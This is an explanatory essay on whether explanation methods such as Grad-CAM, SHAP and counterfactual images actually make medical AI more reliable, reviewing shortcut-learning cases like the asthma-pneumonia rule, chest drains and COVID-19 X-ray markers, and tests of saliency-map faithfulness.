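# What medical AI shows about whether interpretability improves reliability

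## What is claimed when explanations are said to make medical AI reliable

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from patient data and uses them to make estimates or write text about a new patient. Nobody can follow most of these programs by reading them. A neural network that processes a chest X-ray multiplies and adds many millions of numbers to produce a single score, such as 0.92 for a collapsed lung. Interpretability research, which many authors call explainable AI, tries to explain such results in terms people can understand. Its advocates often argue that this improves reliability, because a doctor or an engineer who can see why a model gave an answer should be better at catching the wrong ones.

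The claim that explanations make medical AI reliable sounds close to obvious, which is perhaps why people seldom spell it out. Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, complain of "a general sense of murkiness" about what interpretability means. They report that earlier surveys trace the demand for it to a mismatch between training, which optimises a model for its score on test data, and the needs of hospitals, which care about costs and benefits that the score leaves out. People hope that explanations will make up for what the score omits.

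### Medical AI in use

Regulators are most familiar with AI systems that read medical images. These systems analyse X-rays, scans and other images, mark suspected disease, or move urgent cases to the front of the queue. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises such software as a medical device and lists the products that companies may sell in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency last updated the list on 4 September 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), a log of its announcements. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices that month, 163 more than a year earlier. Of these, 1,230 are for radiology and 154 for cardiology, the second-largest category. All but 61 came to market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially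 equivalent" to one already on sale, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. The count of authorised devices does not show how many hospitals use each one.

Risk scores use the patient's record instead of an image. They combine laboratory values, vital signs and past diagnoses to estimate, for example, the chance that a patient will return to hospital within a month. The US health department's office for health information technology, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

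Language-model assistants are the newest kind of medical AI and have spread fastest. They generate text, such as record summaries, draft letters and answers to clinical questions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their record systems and a further 24.7% planned to add it within a year. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) puts physicians' use of AI of any kind at 81%, up from 38% in 2023. Nearly 40% use it to summarise research and standards of care, according to the association's full survey report. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that more than half of physicians surveyed by Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors, use AI every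 day.

Mesko reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that runs on generative AI. Part of the reason is legal. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress excluded administrative software from the definition of a device, along with some decision-support software that lets a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A product's ability to show the basis for its output may therefore help determine whether the FDA examines it at all.

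Image readers and risk scores mostly follow what Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, call "one model for one clinical objective". An assistant that writes about any subject has no single objective, so its errors are harder to count and its explanations are harder to check.

### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations in medical AI are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model is trained. For images, the most common kind is the saliency map, or heatmap, which colours each part of a picture by how much it supposedly influenced the prediction.

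Grad-CAM is a widely used recipe for heatmaps. An image network contains, near its end, a stack of coarse grids, each of which registers where some learned pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM measures how much the score for a diagnosis would change if the values in a grid rose slightly, and averages that over the grid to get one weight. It then adds the grids up by weight and discards negative totals:

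heat at a position = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Here each A is a grid's value at that position and each w is the grid's weight. Software stretches the result over the original image. In many common networks the grid is only seven cells by seven, so the smooth overlay comes from just 49 numbers.

LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It hides random patches of the image, records how the score changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest weights become the explanation. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the inputs one at a time and averages how much each one changes the prediction over every possible order. These shares add up exactly to the difference between the patient's prediction and a baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average patient's 10% risk of dying, and this patient's predicted risk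 is 30%. SHAP might assign 12 of the 20 extra percentage points to a blood test, 5 to age and 3 to low blood pressure. For risk scores, the output is usually a bar chart, but the same calculation can be used to colour an image.

Other methods explain by example. A system can retrieve the past patients whose images are closest to the new one in the model's internal representation and show what those patients turned out to have. To produce a counterfactual image, a second model alters the patient's own image until the prediction flips, and the differences between the two versions suggest what mattered. Concept-based methods explain predictions in clinical terms, such as "irregular border" for a mole. Some measure how strongly a concept affects an existing model. Others build a model that must first estimate the concepts and then derive the diagnosis from them.

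An inherently interpretable model needs no second method to explain it, because people can read the model itself. A typical example has one curve for each variable, such as age or blood pressure, showing how much risk that variable adds. The model's calculation is just the sum of these contributions, so the reader can see all of it. Language models can write a rationale, a passage of prose giving reasons for the answer. The model generates this passage the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the stated reasons match the computation behind the answer.

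An explanation's faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model computes, is easily confused with its plausibility, or how sensible it looks to a human expert. A heatmap that highlights the diseased part of a lung is plausible, but it is faithful only if those pixels largely determined the model's score.

Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that has developed mostly around general-purpose models. Researchers try to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal components and representations, and they test an explanation by intervening on those components. They work with activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations to test what information they contain. It might show, for example, that a network for lung disease also encodes the patient's sex. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network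 that rewrites the activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature has a meaning people can understand. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to change its output.

### Reliability as something to count

Reliability here means how often a system, or a person using it, is right in real use, including at new sites and for every group of patients. An invented example shows why it matters to include every group. A model reads the chest X-rays of 100 patients, 20 of whom have a collapsed lung. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, so most of the affected patients in the hospital's archive already have one. Because a drain is evidence of treatment, a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence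 of the disease.

| Group | Patients | Flagged | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 14 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 6 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| Healthy lung, drain | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Healthy lung, no drain | 76 | 6 | 70 | 92% |
| All | 100 | 24 | 88 | 88% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst. That subgroup is patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, for whom accuracy is 33%. They most need the diagnosis because nobody has treated them yet.

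AUROC, the figure papers quote most, is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 20 ill and 80 healthy patients form 1,600 pairs. If the model's only scores are "flag" and "no flag", it ranks 1,152 pairs correctly, ranks 32 incorrectly and ties on 416. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUROC of 0.85. Among the 82 patients without a drain, the AUROC is 0.63.

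External validation means testing a model on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. If a second hospital took its X-rays before anyone had inserted a drain, the same model would catch about one in three of its collapsed lungs. Baydili and colleagues point out more generally that high accuracy on stored cases does not show that a test is useful in diagnosis, since performance may fall with new populations and institutions.

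The table reveals the shortcut without any explanation of the model's output. It only required someone to record which patients had drains. An explanation would be useful where nobody had thought to record the cue.

### The claim in five premises

The argument that explanations make medical AI reliable can now be set out in steps:

1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. It shows the fault.
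3. Someone recognises the fault.
4. That person can act on it.
5. The action improves results in use.

If all five premises hold for a given fault, the explanation has made the system, or the people using it, more reliable. But each premise can be false while the ones before it are true. In the drain example, a heatmap may faithfully mark the region that produced the score and still not reveal the fault, because the tube and the collapsed lung lie in the same part of the chest. Even if the heatmap traces the tube exactly, a radiologist late in a shift may take it as a sign that the model has found the right place. A radiologist who does see the problem can disregard the score for that patient but cannot retrain the model. Disregarding the score may not help either, because a radiologist who stops trusting the model after one bad heatmap could go on to overrule it in cases where it was right.

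If each step succeeded four times in five, given that the earlier ones had, only about a third of faults would lead to better results. The success rate is invented, but it shows why good evidence for one premise alone does little to support the whole claim. Much writing on interpretability stops well before the last premise. The five elements that Wang and colleagues distil (localizability, visual recognizability, physical attribution, model transparency and actionability) describe what an explanation should be like. They extend as far as the ability to act, but don't include better results for patients.

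If one step fails, explanations can't improve reliability in this way, but other methods still can. A hospital can find faults by testing the model on new patients, and fix them without knowing the model's reasons. Explanations can also still be useful for other purposes, since Wang and colleagues list education and mechanistic understanding among the goals of interpretability, and neither depends on catching errors. Even an unfaithful heatmap could help by prompting a doctor to look twice, but the benefit would come from the prompt rather than the explanation, and a plain reminder might work as well.

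The premises concern faults in the model, but the clinician may also be at fault, for example when about to dismiss a correct warning. A good explanation could then persuade the clinician to heed it. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Persuasion helps only with the first. People already show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence, and an explanation such as a heatmap can harm patients through false reassurance if it creates or strengthens confidence in a wrong output.

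Whether an explanation improves reliability also depends on who reads it. A developer has time to go through thousands of explanations, notice that hundreds of them highlight chest drains, and change the training data. But a developer without medical training may not recognise a chest drain. A clinician would recognise it immediately, but sees one patient at a time, has minutes to decide, and has access only to the model's output. A regulator sees what the manufacturer submits and can refuse or restrict the product, but cannot correct individual readings. The knowledge to recognise a fault and the power to remove it often belong to different people, so an explanation that doesn't help a clinician might still help a developer, or the reverse.

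Testing the whole chain requires comparing clinicians who have the model's predictions and explanations with clinicians who have only the predictions, to see whether the first group does better. A comparison with unaided clinicians cannot separate the explanation's effect from the prediction's. Researchers mostly test the effect of explanations in reader studies, experiments outside live care in which clinicians judge the same kind of cases with and without AI help. Few studies test it in live care. Prospective trials are scarce even for the devices themselves. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial.

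## Whether explanations uncovered shortcut learning

Shortcut learning is a fair test for explanations because the fault is a specific cue that an explanation should be able to show. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) gives the usual definition from Robert Geirhos and colleagues, that deep networks tend to adopt decision rules that work on benchmark data but fail when conditions change. In medicine, the cue often comes from how a hospital treats or photographs its patients. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains, pen marks beside skin lesions, and the position of patients in COVID-19 X-rays. Test patients from the same hospital have the same cues, so a model can score well on them by relying on those cues instead of signs of disease.

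An explanation might lead someone to a shortcut that nobody had suspected (discovery) or add evidence about a cue that someone already had in mind (confirmation). Discovery matters more for reliability, because anyone who already suspects a cue can test for it without an explanation, as the drain example showed. It therefore matters, in each of the well-known cases, what people knew before they looked at an explanation.

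### The asthma rule

The oldest and clearest case of an explanation uncovering a shortcut began in the 1990s, when a group centred on the University of Pittsburgh wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. They trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The models' error rates were all within 1% of each other over the range they examined.

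One of the methods was a rule learner, a program that produces "if … then" statements. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) includes a sample rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the blood oxygen is above 47.5. The rule that became famous, that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying, does not appear in that paper. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project, reports that the program learned it from one of the pneumonia datasets.

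The model had learned that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Doctors would not accept it as a fact about asthma itself. Keeping these patients at home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that made the risk low. Testing on the held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because they had received the same care and so the rule held for them too.

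Someone noticed the fault by reading the rule. Knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma confirmed it, and no experiment seems to have been necessary. Ambrosino and colleagues also give a general warning that their database contained only inpatients, so any model learned from it relies on the assumption that patients who do well in hospital would do no worse at home. The asthma rule identified a specific group of patients who might die because of this limitation.

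The asthma rule also led the team to reject the project's neural network as too risky for patients, even though it was more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 on one dataset. They had not found the asthma pattern inside the network. Caruana and colleagues argue that it had "certainly" learned the pattern, while Caruana (2017), in slides for a talk, says "probably". The team knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that the rule learner had missed. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but there they could correct it by changing a single weight.

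In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted an inherently interpretable model to data from the same patients, using one curve per variable and a few terms for pairs of variables. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which cannot be interpreted directly. The asthma pattern reappeared, and the curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation. The curves therefore gave reason to suspect these two additional patterns but did not establish that either was a fault.

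The pneumonia model had 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to go through. A second model in the same paper, for predicting readmission to hospital, had more than 4,000. Each term could be read on its own, but there were too many for anyone to read them all, so the paper shows the six largest terms for each of three patients instead of examining the whole model.

### Detectors that recognised the hospital

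In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested X-ray models on patients from hospitals outside the training data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

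Much of the model's apparent skill came from telling the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test set. The model itself scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

The heatmaps in this study explain another network, which was trained to identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and this token has since become the standard illustration of the case. But the maps also showed many other signs of the hospital, which would have remained if the token had been cropped out. Each map had 49 cells, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify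 an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

To confirm that models exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues changed the training data. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap because the researchers varied the suspected cause and measured the effect.

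The study's networks could also separate Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those of its inpatient wards without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. The team found this cue only by reviewing the images by hand.

### COVID-19 and the arrows

In 2020 many groups published networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays, often with reported accuracies above 90%. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they first tested the models on new datasets, found that performance dropped, and only then looked for the cause. They used saliency maps, generated versions of the images,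 and manual edits.

The maps frequently highlighted the letters that mark left and right, which were styled differently in the COVID-19 and negative image collections. They also highlighted arrows that appeared in only one data source, as well as the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in these places, which suggested that the two collections differed in how patients had been positioned. Some maps did highlight the lungs, and a person who saw only those would have been reassured.

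Here the explanations did discover something, since a drop in accuracy does not show which cue caused it. But an ordinary test had already shown that a fault existed, and Zech and colleagues had already made markers an obvious possible cause. Editing only the marker in an image can then settle whether it matters, because if the score changes, it must depend on the marker.

DeGrave and colleagues go further and conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients. They argue that testing at outside hospitals is not sufficient, because a shortcut may work there too. This is correct, and Zech and colleagues make the same point about portable scanners, which hospitals everywhere use for their sicker patients. But it does not follow that explanations will catch what outside testing misses. Sorting the test images by scanner type would also expose that shortcut,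 if somebody thought to check scanner type. The strongest argument for explanations is that they might suggest what to sort by.

The University of Washington's Allen School announced the journal version of the study in 2021. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022) then tested five networks within and across datasets to measure how much bias had inflated the published results. One of the five, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but Imaging Technology News could not determine whether anyone had used it for patient care. DeGrave thought clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent because doctors had a laboratory test. The explanations came after the models were published, but probably before the models could do much harm.

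### Chest drains, found among the errors

No explanation uncovered the collapsed-lung shortcut, although it is the example that writers on explanations most like to cite. Radiologists who knew the public NIH collection were aware that many of its collapsed lungs had already been treated with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues mention in 2018 that a network might learn to detect the tube. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues measured the effect in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They use "hidden stratification" for the general problem, in which a label such as "collapsed lung" covers several distinct groups of patients and the average score conceals a group in which the model does badly.

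In a method called error auditing, a radiologist looked through the images that a standard network had got wrong. Cases without drains were noticeably common among the collapsed lungs it had missed. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. The network's positive predictions were also correct less often in the group without drains (60%) than in the group with them (90%).

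The same study tested a way to find the groups automatically. A standard clustering program sorted the collapsed-lung images by similarity, using the numbers the network computes just before its final answer. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few. This method uses the model's internal values but does not explain any prediction. It failed on a collection of bone X-rays, where the clusters did not separate the groups already known to be difficult.

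Error auditing can also fail, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on an auditor recognising the pattern, and a rare group may produce too few errors for any pattern to appear. The drain finding has held up: *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* reports that performance falls on both the NIH collection and CheXpert, a separate collection from Stanford, when the researchers leave out images with drains. Others have since used the drain to test methods of repairing a model.

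### Race, a cue without a location

Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but earlier studies had found that X-ray models are less accurate for some racial groups. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, including at hospitals outside the training data.

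The researchers then tried to find out how the network identified race. They produced Grad-CAM heatmaps for random cases from each task, and five radiologists inspected them, according to *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study. The published paper calls the result "non-contributory". No region consistently informed the predictions. Covering the highlighted areas reduced the AUROC, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher, so the network could still use information elsewhere in the image.

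Other experiments suggest why the heatmaps were of so little use. In the preprint, blanking out any one of nine squares of the image left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91, and a network that saw only a single square scored between 0.60 and 0.88. Networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. A heatmap shows where a cue is located, and this cue seems to be present in nearly every part of the image. The obvious substitutes for the cue did not explain the networks' performance either. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build combined gave 0.65.

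It is less clear that diagnostic networks have a fault here. In the preprint, a linear probe for race, applied to a network trained to detect disease, reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients. The network therefore contained information about race, but a probe cannot show that its diagnoses depend on that information. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability". This claim combines their result with disparities measured in other studies and goes further than their own experiments.

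However, a later study of heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, reports that networks predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, and that the race predictions did not carry over well between institutions. Its experiments traced the race predictions to known characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. Cues that people cannot see can also be medically useful. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites work in which networks predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays and helped to account for pain that doctors' usual readings left unexplained. Even an explanation that perfectly identified an unfamiliar cue would not establish whether it was a shortcut or a real medical sign that nobody has recognized yet.

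### Altered images for physicians to inspect

Generated images can show changes that aren't confined to one part of a picture, which heatmaps cannot. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to audit five classifiers of skin lesions. The audit makes two counterfactual versions of a photograph, one that the classifier rates as more likely to be cancer and one as less likely. Physicians then describe in medical terms how the two versions differ.

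Some of the differences were features that dermatologists also look for, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, neither of which should decide a diagnosis. The physicians could notice colour balance without anyone suspecting it in advance, so this counts as discovery. But the audit identifies only possible shortcuts, because a generator may change several features together if they occur together in its training photographs, and the physicians may then name the wrong one. Changing only the colour balance of real photographs would be a cleaner test. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, presents the audit as a chance for developers to correct such problems, but the corrections still have to be made.

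| Case | What first raised suspicion | What the explanation added | What confirmed the fault | Role of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and pneumonia | Reading a learned rule | The rule itself | Knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma | Discovery |
| Pneumonia and hospital | Lower scores in Indiana, unequal disease rates | A metal token as one sign of the hospital | Training on groups with altered disease rates | Supporting detail for a suspected shortcut |
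| COVID-19 | Lower scores on new datasets | Markers, arrows, image edges | Altered images | Discovery of cues, after tests had shown a fault |
| Chest drains | A radiologist's review of errors | None used | Separate scores with and without drains | None |
| Race | Unequal accuracy between groups | No usable location | Reliance in diagnosis still unproven | Tried without success |
| Skin lesions | Comparing generated images | Skin texture, colour balance | Needs a separate test | Discovery of candidates |

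An explanation prompted the investigation in only two of the six cases, and both times it showed people what the cue was, either in a sentence or as a visible change. None of the investigations began with a heatmap. These six famous cases are a poor sample because researchers publish the shortcuts they find, and nobody can count the ones they missed partly because a heatmap looked reassuring. Experiments in which researchers plant a shortcut avoid this problem, since the researchers know what there is to find.

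Researchers studying whole datasets discovered all of these shortcuts, and no clinician discovered one by looking at the explanation for a patient they were treating.

### Searching for groups instead of reading explanations

Recent work has mostly taken the same approach as the chest-drain study. *Beyond Metadata (2026)* observes that the groups in which a model fails often do not match anything in the patient's record. Some training methods raise worst-group accuracy, but they generally need someone to define the groups or supply a good approximation. The paper's method, CAPRA, is meant to find such groups when the records are incomplete.

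*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis (2026)* describes the limits of existing ways to find hidden failures. Splitting patients by recorded attributes misses whatever nobody recorded. Software that flags unusual images catches gross outliers but overlooks slight differences in how a scanner captured the image. Clustering images by the network's internal numbers, which had worked for drains, may also miss such differences, because training encourages a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to its task. The paper instead proposes examining the frequencies in the image itself, roughly its mixture of fine texture and broad shapes.

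The paradox probably matters less for shortcuts than for other hidden failures. A network that relies on a drain must represent the drain somehow, and clustering can use that representation. The network may not represent a faint change in image quality that only confuses it. Either method produces a set of images on which the model does badly, and someone with medical training still has to look through them and work out what the patients have in common.

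## Whether an explanation describes the model it explains

The heatmaps in the well-known shortcut cases added little, possibly because they did not show what the networks were computing. A radiologist can judge whether a heatmap is plausible but cannot see whether it accurately reflects the network's calculation.

A map can look plausible without reflecting how the model works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied guided backpropagation to a network that recognises objects in photographs. This method traces the network's score back to individual pixels, dropping negative influences along the way. For a photograph of a bird, it produced a map that showed the bird. The map still showed the bird after the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, which left the network unable to recognise anything.

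A heatmap can also look odd and still describe the model accurately. In *Grad-CAM*, the paper that introduced the method, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search. It was only 82% accurate on new pictures. The heatmaps marked faces and hair, which seem irrelevant to a person's profession. But 78% of the search results for doctors showed men, and 93% of those for nurses showed women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, the retrained network reached 90%. This suggests that the heatmaps had described the first network accurately. They helped to find a shortcut, although, as with the COVID-19 detectors, the poor test result came first.

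### How Grad-CAM divides a score over the image

Grad-CAM weights each of a network's coarse grids, or feature maps, by its average effect on the score. Call the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each with Z cells, and call the score for a diagnosis S. The effect of a single cell is its gradient, meaning how much S changes per unit of increase in that cell. The average gradient over the Z cells of a feature map is its weight, w₁, w₂ and so on. The weighted sum at each position is the uncut map:

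U = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

Selvaraju and colleagues then replace its negative values with zero, because they want to show only what speaks for the diagnosis.

Many common networks end in a particularly simple way. They average each feature map over the whole image (global average pooling) and put the averages through one linear layer:

S = b + v₁ × mean(A₁) + v₂ × mean(A₂) + …

Here v₁ and v₂ are the layer's weights and b is a constant. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced the forerunner of Grad-CAM for networks of this type. Raising one cell of A₁ by 1 raises its mean by 1/Z, and so raises S by v₁/Z. The gradient is the same in every cell, and the Grad-CAM weight is therefore w₁ = v₁/Z. Averaging the uncut map over all positions then gives

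mean(U) = (v₁/Z) × mean(A₁) + (v₂/Z) × mean(A₂) + … = (S − b)/Z

The average of the map equals the score, apart from two constants. For example, suppose a two-by-two grid has two feature maps, with v₁ = 2, v₂ = −1 and b = 0. Since Z is 4, the Grad-CAM weights are 0.5 and −0.25.

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | Uncut map | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
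| Bottom left | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

The score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. The values in the uncut map's four cells also add up to 4, so their mean is 1.

So the map divides the score over the image. A wrong score would divide just as exactly, so a bright heatmap does not give a doctor independent evidence that a high score is right. The map does show where the score comes from, which can be informative, for instance when most of it comes from outside the patient's body. This location is approximate because each cell of the map responds to a wide area of the original image.

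The usual display also hides part of the calculation. The cut removes the bottom-right cell, which counted against the diagnosis, so the visible heat adds up to 5 instead of 4. Software then rescales the map so the hottest cell always gets the strongest colour. If every value in the two feature maps were a tenth as large, the score would fall from 4 to 0.4, but the picture would look the same.

Grad-CAM loses this exactness for networks that end differently. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the problem to the way Grad-CAM averages gradients. Suppose the last layer gives each cell its own weight, and a 2×2 feature map holds 4 in both top cells and 0 in both bottom cells. If the weights are 3 at top left, −1 at top right and 0 elsewhere, the top-left cell adds 12 to the score and the top-right cell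 subtracts 4. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and gives both top cells a heat of 2, so it highlights a cell that lowered the score. HiResCAM, their alternative, multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which here is its weight, and so gives the correct contributions of 12 and −4. They prove that HiResCAM is exact for any image network whose feature maps feed a single linear layer. For networks with several final layers, they know of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee.

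People seem to prefer Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's, though Grad-CAM's are less faithful. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, each pair made from the same network and the same photograph. For 18 of 20 kinds of object, the workers more often said Grad-CAM's map was the one focused on the object. For sofas, the split was 80% to 13%. In two of the paper's chest CT examples, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. A doctor who believed the Grad-CAM maps would have blamed the network for a fault it probably did not have.

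### Tests with randomised networks

Few explanation methods come with a proof that they describe the model, so researchers have to test them by experiment. The bird example comes from a test in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights in 17 stages, from the output back towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. An explanation that looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels.

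Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients, a method that multiplies the image by an average of gradients, gave a mixed result. Its positive and negative values became scrambled almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the map still looked like a bird, because multiplying by the image makes the image show through whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

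Different tests of faithfulness can disagree. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the changes with the maps. The rank correlations were weak. The highest was 0.261, for Grad-CAM combined with guided backpropagation, just ahead of 0.254 for Grad-CAM alone. Two years later, that combination failed the randomisation tests.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the task. It used images that contained two objects, only one of which decided the label. On these images, guided backpropagation marked the deciding object and passed the test, giving a clearly different map for a random network. A failure may therefore reflect the test images as well as the method. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. Researchers still apply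 the test to new designs, and sometimes read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed greatly under randomisation and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers have more often asked whether heatmaps find the disease. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia. They compared each map with the regions marked as diseased, using a measure that approaches 1 when the map picks out the marked pixels and no others. They used the average of all the marked regions in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient,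 as a low baseline. They also trained separate networks to locate the disease directly and used these as a high baseline.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average region, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, located disease significantly better than the average region, a baseline that ignores the patient's own X-ray. But XRAI failed the weight-randomisation test on both collections because its maps changed too little when randomising the weights erased what the network had learned. Guided backpropagation passed, unlike in 2018. Arun and colleagues used different images and a different criterion from the 2018 study. They passed a method if randomising the weights changed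 its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray typically would.

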